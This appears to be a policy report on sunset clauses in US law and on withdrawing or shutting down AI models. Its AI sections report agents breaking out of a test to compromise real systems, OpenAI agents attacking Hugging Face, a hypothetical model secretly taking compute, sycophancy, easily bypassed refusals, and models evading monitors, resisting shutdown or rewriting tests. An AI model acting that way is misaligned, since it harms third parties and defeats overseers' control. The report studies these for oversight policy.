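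Surveillance continued because the law lets existing court orders run until they expire. The court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that after that they would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government has long known that this transition rule is useful, and Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* notes that it sought fresh approvals ahead of earlier expiry dates. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, though he feared that companies would start refusing to cooperate.

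By 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to put a renewal of Section 702 into the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Warner, who supports Section 702, thinks the renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Civil liberties groups object that members would then get no separate vote on whether to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. Trump has said he opposes renewal unless it comes with his elections bill.

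### The assault weapons ban

The 1994 federal ban covered certain semi-automatic guns and new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Congress set it to expire after ten years. The House had approved the ban by only two votes, so it may well have needed the expiry date to pass.

Unlike most temporary laws, the ban got a serious evaluation before it expired. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper et al., 2004), a study for the Justice Department's research institute, found that the share of gun crimes involving the banned weapons had fallen by 17% to 72% in the places examined. But those weapons had accounted for at most about 8% of gun crime before the ban, and the use of large magazines had not clearly fallen. People could keep the guns and magazines they already owned, and tens of millions of large magazines were still in circulation. Koper and his colleagues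 thought it was too early for a firm verdict and expected renewal to have at most a small effect on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure.

The study did not determine whether Congress renewed the assault weapons ban. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add a ten-year renewal of it to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun lobby then opposed the whole bill, and the Senate defeated it 90–8. The House never voted on renewal. The ban expired on 13 September 2004, and Congress has not restored it.

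Ten years was too short to judge the gun ban because guns last for decades and the ban exempted existing ones. Developers replace frontier models within months, so the effects of a rule for new models could appear much sooner. Faster replacement would not help if the harm the rule prevents is very rare.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) are the closest parallel to a law against AI catastrophes. They were meant to prevent rare, deliberate attacks that could kill many people, and relied on security plans, inspections and checks on who could access dangerous material. The federal cybersecurity agency, which ran the programme, screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed 3,200 as high-risk, according to HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*, an account from inside the agency. More than a quarter of the high-risk facilities were in the country's largest urban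 areas.

Congress first authorised the chemical plant security programme in 2006 for three years and extended it many times. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew it for two more years. Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate before the summer recess, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). He argued that companies already have a reason to protect hazardous chemicals, and offered to let the bill pass with an amendment against duplicate federal programmes. The Senate could still have held an ordinary vote, but that takes more floor time. Axios expected a renewal by September. More than three years later the programme remains lapsed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

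When the law expired, the agency could no longer inspect high-risk sites. It had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. At that rate, it would have carried out about 6,400 inspections in the forty months since July 2023, or two for every high-risk site, and found gaps in more than 2,100 of them. Companies no longer had to keep the fences, cameras and other protections they had installed. The agency also stopped receiving reports of where dangerous chemicals were. It could only help companies that asked for it.

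Checks against the terrorist watchlist also ended. The agency had screened about 300 new names a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks* reported the agency's estimate that 36,000 people had gone unscreened in the first four months, and HS Today reported 41,000. Both figures appear to be the old daily average multiplied by the number of days. Nobody knows how many of the unscreened people, if any, had terrorist ties.

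All these numbers come from an agency that wanted its programme back, and they measure lost work rather than harm. But waiting for harm would be a poor test, because three years without an attack would be statistically compatible with a yearly chance of attack as high as 63%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. It is therefore hard for either side to show whether the programme's absence is dangerous. A lapse in rules against catastrophic AI misuse could last just as long, because nothing visible would happen until it was too late to prevent a catastrophe.

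### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits over the threat information they share with one another and the government. Its ten-year term ended without a renewal on 30 September 2025, and the government shut down the next day. Congress restored the law in the agreement to reopen the government. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the law lapsed again briefly in early 2026, and Congress then extended it twice more, first to September and then to 11 December.

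Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the first lapse seems to have had limited effects on sharing. The law protects voluntary sharing, so companies could continue if they accepted the legal risk, whereas chemical inspectors had no authority to continue their work. A longer lapse might do more damage. Business groups warned in July that the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats depends on the law's protections.

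None of the extensions lasted a full year. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want Congress to keep a provision in the House defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. Rand Paul, who now chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Congress originally passed the law for ten years, has since kept it in force through temporary extensions for more than a year, and has not decided whether to change it.

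Congress revived this law partly because it could attach the renewal to government funding bills. It could have done the same for the chemical programme but did not. Industry support doesn't explain the difference, since chemical companies wanted their programme renewed too.

### What theory predicted

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that end dates can be useful when lawmakers face a new risk they don't understand. They can act at once, learn from the result, and correct the law when it comes up for renewal. He also expected end dates to change how lawmakers bargain, making a law easier to pass at first and harder to keep.

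The cases fit Gersen's argument about bargaining well. Someone who could never have repealed the chemical programme stopped its renewal, and opponents of warrantless searches won concessions they might not have obtained for a law without an end date. His argument about information holds up less well. Congress did tighten Section 702 after years of reports about improper searches, but a leaker supplied the decisive facts about Section 215, and a good study of the assault weapons ban had little visible influence on whether it was renewed.

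Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, is more sceptical. In *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), she found that Congress often put end dates on tax cuts to make them look cheaper, because official cost estimates cover a limited number of years. Congress set the large 2001 tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010 without any serious plan to reconsider them then. It extended them for two years and made most of them permanent in early 2013. Each approaching deadline also gives legislators a chance to seek campaign contributions from people who want a renewal. Congress introduced a tax credit for business research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2015. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011), Kysar argued that permanent laws should usually be the default.

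Kysar's criticism applies best where a few well-organised companies benefit from a law, as they would from the preemption of state AI laws. Congress could end up renewing temporary preemption on schedule, as it does with tax credits, while lobbyists pay to keep it in force. Her criticism applies less to chemical security, where the benefit is spread across everyone living near a plant and no group has as much reason to fight for every renewal.

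*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), by the European legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, discusses a more demanding kind of temporary law, which tries out a new rule on a limited scale for a fixed period and is evaluated before the rule is applied more widely. None of the federal laws described here was designed that way. The assault weapons ban applied nationwide from the first day, so researchers had no part of the country without it for comparison. Chemical attacks are too rare to compare between regions, so even a well-designed experiment would struggle to measure a law's effect on them. It could measure security gaps instead, provided those gaps predict attacks.

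Temporary laws often go unevaluated. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (2018) found that Israeli legislators seldom used them in the experimental, evidence-based way that theorists recommend. A law restricting family reunification for Palestinians, for example, began as a one-year measure in 2003, and parliament kept renewing it until 2021. It lapsed that July because coalition politics led to a tied vote, and parliament passed a new version the following March.

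### What makes a review real

Texas has permanent staff who start reviewing an agency more than a year before the vote, and a bill whose main subject is that agency. Congress had neither in the other cases. The Texas staff can't stop politicians from blocking the bill to win concessions on something else, but they do give legislators a public report on whether the agency works. For Section 702, some of the best evidence was in a secret court ruling. A review is unlikely to affect the vote if the people being reviewed control when the evidence comes out.

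A law's term also has to be long enough for its effects to appear. The surveillance law's 180-day term was long enough for Congress to find fault with the procedure, but ten years was too short to measure the assault weapons ban's effect on violence. Evaluators of a law against rare disasters may have to check whether inspections find problems and whether companies fix them.

Renewal becomes automatic when supporters control the timetable and few outsiders are paying attention, as with the Patriot Act extensions before 2013. An accidental lapse is more likely when floor time is scarce and a small group can make a renewal take up more of it. Broad support then offers little protection, as with the chemical programme, which won a 409–1 vote, and the surveillance powers, which won 80–16 in the Senate. A wind-down period makes a lapse less harmful. Section 702 has a nine-month wind-down, whereas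 chemical inspections stopped at once. But a wind-down also reduces the pressure to decide, which may be one reason Section 702 had still not been renewed in November.

These conclusions rest on a few mostly famous cases. People write more about laws that cause a fight at the deadline than about the many temporary provisions that pass their renewal dates with little notice. It is also hard to tell which reforms Congress would have passed without end dates, because there is no comparison case in which the same laws lacked them. Even the best Texas result is limited evidence. If all 15 sunset bills of 2023 had been needed to keep an agency alive, 15 successes out of 15 would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, close to the 20% chance of losing a good rule assumed in the earlier calculation.

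## What can and cannot be undone after deployment

Withdrawing an AI model can have the same limitation as the assault weapons ban, which left existing guns in circulation. The developer may stop supplying the model without recovering the copies other people hold or undoing what the model has already done. A law that says only that a deployment must be "reversible" could mean any of four things.

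| What the developer undoes | What makes it possible | Rough time needed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service, by refusing further requests | Control of the servers | Minutes to hours | Copies on other servers; customers who can't manage without the model |
| The new version, by restoring an earlier one | A working older version and enough chips to run it | Hours to days | The same fault in the older version; software that only works with the new one |
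| The copies, by retrieving or disabling them | A short list of holders who have to comply | Days to weeks | Publication or theft |
| The effects, by repairing what the model did | Early discovery and good records | Days to years, if ever | Harm nobody noticed; information that has spread; injuries |

### Stopping a hosted model

A developer can stop a hosted model by refusing all requests, or restrict it by refusing some. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident plan for AI developers based on cybersecurity practice, sorts the options into five groups. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features such as web browsing, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down.

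The milder options matter because a full shutdown can break every product built on the model, which gives the developer a strong reason to hesitate before ordering one. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, people misuse a model after the company raises its hourly request limit. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services and energy companies.

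Such a list can also be a weak point. In another scenario, attackers keep getting dangerous material out of a hosted model despite its filters. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides against it, because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

Some failures do serious damage before people can meet to decide what to do. In 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdowns for this reason, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest them for AI models too. They also want developers to decide in advance who may stop a model without asking for approval. In their third scenario, a problem starts at night, and the head of the security team shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep.

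Automatic triggers produce false alarms, which cut off customers needlessly and lead staff to ignore warnings. The paper proposes letting weak evidence trigger mild restrictions, such as filtering some outputs, and requiring much stronger evidence for a shutdown. That seems sensible, though it assumes that dangerous failures start small enough to give a warning.

Competition can also discourage a developer from withdrawing a faulty model, because customers can move to a competitor whose model may have the same fault. Governments can counter this pressure by ordering a model off the market, if the law lets them.

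### Going back to an earlier version

The developer of a hosted model combines its weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters and tools. Version control keeps a record of each combination, so that engineers know what was running on a given day and can restore it. In a staged rollout, they send a small share of requests to a new version and raise the share if the results are good. To roll back, they send the requests to the old version again.

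In April 2025, OpenAI had to roll back an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. They began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

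The rollback was complete about four days after the rollout ended, and it took only one of those days. Detecting the problem earlier would have saved more time than rolling back faster.

OpenAI had first tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. A staged rollout can therefore fail even when the first users are typical, if the developer measures approval and the fault makes users like the model more.

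OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy, promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and planned an extra phase in which volunteers try some updates early.

A rollback helps only if the older version is better in the respect that matters. In the night-time scenario, a model has secretly taken over computing power meant for other users, and the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether the earlier model would do the same. Older models may also have weaker safeguards. Going back from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would give attackers a less capable model that refuses them less often.

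Customers' software can also complicate a rollback. If a company's product sends the new model documents that are too long for the old one, the product will fail after the rollback even though the old model works correctly.

### Copies that nobody can recall

If a developer deletes published weights from the internet, the copies that people have already downloaded, changed or passed on keep working. The developer can no longer monitor how people use those copies, ban users or improve the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent.

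The safeguards built into released model weights are weak. Monitoring and filters run on the developer's servers, so copies run elsewhere lack them unless the operator adds them. A developer can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its cyber tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with little effort.

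A developer may also lose control of copies without publishing the weights, because thieves can steal them and partners sometimes hold them legitimately. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who can use a model, who has the full weights and where each copy runs. They also recommend contracts that require partners to carry out any restriction the developer decides on. A recall is realistic with five partners under such contracts, but nobody can keep track of every copy once the weights are on public websites.

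Cloud companies offer a partial substitute. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, most of which are in data centres owned by a few companies. Those companies could help trace a harmful service to the customer behind it and shut it down, even if the model is open. This works poorly for small-scale use and gets less useful with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

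### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a hosted one. Suppose a company withdraws a model two months after release because it is too good at cyberattacks. If open models catch up six months after that release, the withdrawal keeps the capability scarce for only four months.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days before an open model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. By 3 December, Kimi's figure had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better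 open model. The gap at release is more useful for judging how long a withdrawal would matter.

Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed closed models since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. In October 2025, it had put the gap at about three months. At the longer-run rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates, 8 points would take almost seven months, so closed models must have improved unusually fast.

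Open models seem to be further behind on cyberattacks than in general. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model in October. AISI had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but in a simulated attack on a company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the much larger jump that closed models made in April.

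There are also signs that the gap is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models, many of them open, could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on chips and better defences against distillation. Estimates range from two to nine months, and there is no agreement on whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so a regulator would be unwise to count on more than a few months.

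AISI treats those months as a head start for defenders who can use the best closed models. Withdrawing a model from everyone, including these defenders, would waste some of that head start.

### The case for open weights

The strongest defence of open weights starts from the same fact as the objection, which is that nobody can take an open model away. A hospital or a university can therefore build on one without worrying that the supplier will change or discontinue it. It can also run the model on its own computers and keep its patients' or students' data there. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires the weights. Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's long cyber tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

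Defenders of computer systems also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

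Some recent evidence supports Papadatos. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A cheap model shortens the time an attacker needs, but even after defenders write a fix, millions of people remain exposed until they update.

Delangue's argument is stronger when several open models can already do what a new one does, because releasing one more adds little risk. The irreversible step is publishing the first open model with a dangerous new capability. A rule could therefore leave most open releases alone and require testing only when a model goes clearly beyond what is already available for download. Someone would still have to measure whether a model does, which would involve the usual difficulties of capability tests.

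### What a model has already done

Shutting down a model prevents further actions but does not undo what it has already done. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example. During a test that should have had no internet connection, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public website. The website's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, where the model obtained credentials and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

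Taking the package down prevented more downloads but did not repair the 15 systems. Repair could begin only once somebody knew about the damage, and that took much longer. Anthropic discovered the incident in July, when it searched 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It also found two other cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and identified all three cases a day later. It tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

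How much an organisation can repair depends on what the model did. It can replace stolen passwords, rebuild an infected machine and restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of information. In one of Anthropic's other cases, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. The company can fix the weakness, but if data leaves its control, it can't be certain that no copy remains.

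O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user has already sent dangerous instructions to many other people, containment has failed, but remediation can still stop the next user from getting similar instructions. O'Brien and colleagues also discuss refunds and other compensation, which may be all a developer can offer for some losses.

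Ordinary conversations have lasting effects too. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 gave users a less flattering model, but it couldn't reverse decisions people had already made on the withdrawn version's advice. OpenAI probably doesn't know how many such decisions there were.

Anthropic could investigate because it had kept the records of its tests. A law could require developers to keep records of what agents do in other people's systems, such as which files they change and which accounts they use. Keeping every private conversation would be harder to justify, because the conversations would become a target for thieves and most would never help repair anything.

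### When people depend on a model

A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it is in use. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was also only days old when OpenAI replaced it.

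GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from the menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others were emotionally attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o, but it reversed the decision because customers objected. This is imperfect evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI was replacing an old product and had not announced any danger. A serious risk would have made it easier for the company to resist the objections. Still, these customers had lost one chatbot and had a newer one available. An organisation that runs an essential service on a model would have a much stronger case for getting it back.

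Such an organisation may also have lost the skills to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

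Sometimes the staff who did the work before the model was deployed have left. A benefits office might have had 50 employees who each handled 20 applications a day, or 1,000 in total, but need only ten employees with an AI model. If the developer withdraws the model, those ten can handle 200 applications a day, and the backlog reaches 16,000 after four working weeks. Rehiring and training 40 people would take longer than four weeks. The office could still process the most urgent applications if it knew which 200 to handle each day and its remaining staff had practised doing so by hand.

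A second supplier may not have room for all the customers who need it at once. Suppose two developers each serve 40% of a market and the second can take on a quarter more work. If the first one's model goes down, the second can accept only a quarter of the stranded customers. Two suppliers are also no better than one if both resell the same underlying model, and a customer may not know that they do.

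O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree in advance on what happens when a model becomes unavailable. Critical customers could switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They acknowledge that a contract can settle who is liable without preventing the harm, since a customer may promise to maintain a backup and then neglect it. For some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, they think it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

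### Requirements that a regulator could measure

Written as a general duty, reversibility would be easy to promise and hard to check. A regulator could ask for five more specific things.

| Requirement | What to measure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Minutes from a credible warning until the model answers no more requests | An unannounced drill on part of the service |
| Time to restore | Hours until an earlier, approved version handles normal demand | A real rollback at a quiet time |
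| Control of copies | Number of copies, who holds them and which ones the developer can disable | An audit of data centres and contracts |
| Tested fallback | Share of urgent work that a critical customer can do without the model | A planned day without it |
| Inventory of dependent services | Share of critical services using the model that appear on the developer's list | A survey of hospitals, utilities and similar organisations |

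The two time limits depend on when the clock starts. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback took one day counted from the decision to roll back, and about four counted from the end of the rollout. A developer would prefer counting from the decision, but that would leave out the time staff spent arguing about whether there was a problem, which may be when most of the harm occurs. A law could start the clock at the first credible warning and require developers to log warnings as they arrive. Disputes would arise over what counts as credible. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, had vague doubts before the update was released.

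The percentage of a model's copies that a developer can disable is a misleading measure of control. If the developer disables 99 out of 100 copies, the holder of the last one can make a thousand more. For a dangerous model, the only useful target is therefore all of them. The percentage also excludes stolen copies that the developer doesn't know about, so a regulator would have to look at security as well.

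The inventory is hard to compile because many customers never deal with the developer. A hospital may buy scheduling software from a company that rents the model from a cloud provider. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that identity checks and data sharing could help developers find these indirect users. A regulator can test the inventory by independently looking for critical services that use the model. If it finds 50 and only 40 are in the inventory, the inventory probably misses about a fifth of all such services. The inventory would need good protection, because an attacker could use it to see which services depend on which model.

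Reversibility costs money because a developer has to keep an old model working and have chips available to run it. One fairly cheap method is to serve a small share of customers with the old version all the time, so that engineers notice when it stops working. Fallbacks are more expensive for customers, who must keep people trained for work they rarely do. Requiring that of everyone who uses a chatbot to write emails would be excessive. For most uses, a law could require only the developer's stop and restore drills, adding the fallback and the inventory for services where an interruption could injure people. Developers would also benefit, since even partial reversibility can make it reasonable to deploy a model earlier.

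Business customers often demand contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime, so a developer that has stopped a dangerous model may feel pressure to restore it early to avoid breaching the contract. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for such cases. A statute could write the exception into every contract, so that developers wouldn't have to negotiate it with each customer.

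## Legal powers to block, withdraw or shut down a model

A developer that passes every drill for stopping and restoring a model can still refuse to stop one when there is a real need. A government needs a legal power to overrule that refusal, and the law must specify what triggers an order, who decides, how much proof they need and how the developer can challenge a mistaken order. The EU has had an enforceable power over general-purpose models since August 2026. The United States has no such power written for AI. In June 2026 it used export law instead, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for 19 days.

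| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act (bill, July 2026) | Fable 5 directive (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conditions the developer writes itself | No specific trigger for withdrawal | An incident that has already occurred | A security concern the letter did not explain |
| Who decides | The developer, or a court if the state sues | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce Department |
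| Standard of proof | None for the developer's own decision | "Necessary and appropriate" | The Secretary's determination | None stated |
| Developer's duties | Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Slow or stop the model, keep the evidence, tell users | Deny access to foreign nationals without a license |
| Appeal | Ordinary courts | EU courts | Petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days | Ordinary courts |
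| Copies outside the developer's control | Excluded | Unclear | Not addressed | None published |

### California's shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and stopping all copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer would have had to describe in a written safety plan when it would do this, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that ran large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's training or use of such a model.

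No official could have ordered a shutdown under the bill. The state's attorney general could have sued and asked a court for an injunction, but otherwise the decision would have stayed with the developer.

An earlier version of the bill alarmed open-source developers, who could not have shut down models whose weights they had already published. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended the shutdown duty to cover only copies in the developer's control. Developers could then comply, but the duty did not reach copies of a published model held by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

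### The European power

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The article sets no such test for withdrawal, the most drastic measure. The general EU principle of proportionality partly makes up for this, because a court could annul a withdrawal if a milder measure would have been enough.

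These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Most disputes would probably end this way, because it spares both sides a court case.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the AI Act, based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. A provider that faces a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, but the article on urgent measures gives no comparable period and sets no maximum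 length for the measures. A provider could also argue that the Commission lacked the authority to create this power. The regulation relies on two articles of the AI Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines, and keeping a product off the market is arguably more than a procedural matter.

The Commission's powers to gather evidence are stronger than anything in the American bills. Its evaluators can demand the same access as the provider's employees, including access to the weights. They can also make the provider stop logging their activity, so that it has less chance to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

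The Commission's known steps so far are modest. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers began. Some of these requests concerned security and the monitoring of released models. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Withdrawal would become a realistic prospect only after such an evaluation, except in an emergency.

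It is also unclear how the terms "withdraw" and "recall" apply to models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. Both definitions mention only AI systems, while Article 93 is about models. A court would probably apply them by analogy, but they would fit published weights poorly. "Deployers" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a recall, read literally, would not reach a hobbyist's copy. And because the definitions refer to what a measure *aims* to do, a provider might comply by deleting its download page and asking users to stop using the model.

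The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research and development before placing them on the market. The Commission therefore could not use Article 93 against a model that caused trouble during internal testing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article reposted by Lieu's office, links the two events, although the sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure.

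The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer a model to others as a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of compute to develop, at market prices. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end all access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely.

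The bill also describes a graded response. The mildest step is throttling, which slows the model's output, limits access or reduces its computing power. The next steps are disabling one capability, suspending the model and shutting it down. A company might also have to move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. This resembles the range of corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but the Secretary would only have to consider requiring such a response.

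The graded framework would apply when there is credible evidence that an incident might happen. The Secretary's own emergency power starts later, once an incident *has* occurred. Four kinds of incident count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a model concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
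- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary can therefore act on concealment alone, before anyone has died. The last category is very broad. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that its own faulty program passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, but few people would want Homeland Security to intervene. The bill requires only that the response be proportionate, and does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

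The bill excludes all of these incidents if they occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That makes sense when researchers provoke bad behaviour on purpose in a laboratory, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which plainly does not cover agents that break into another company. It does not define "other structured testing", though, so OpenAI could have argued that the emergency power did not apply. A sentence ending the exclusion once a model affects outside systems would fix this.

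After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied, which the government then verifies. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the Secretary decides. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order has no expiry date, whereas orders under the FRONTIER Act do expire and can also be issued before any incident.

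The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day. At that rate, a company at the $500 million threshold would owe a year's AI revenue after 25 days. A company with $50 billion in revenue takes in about $137 million a day, and might lose less by paying the fine than by switching off its main product. The Secretary could still refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order, and for the largest developers court enforcement would matter more than the fine.

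### How the United States withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to deny Fable 5, and the less restricted Mythos 5, to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026) had a script messaging Fable 5 about once a minute, and the first refusal came at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

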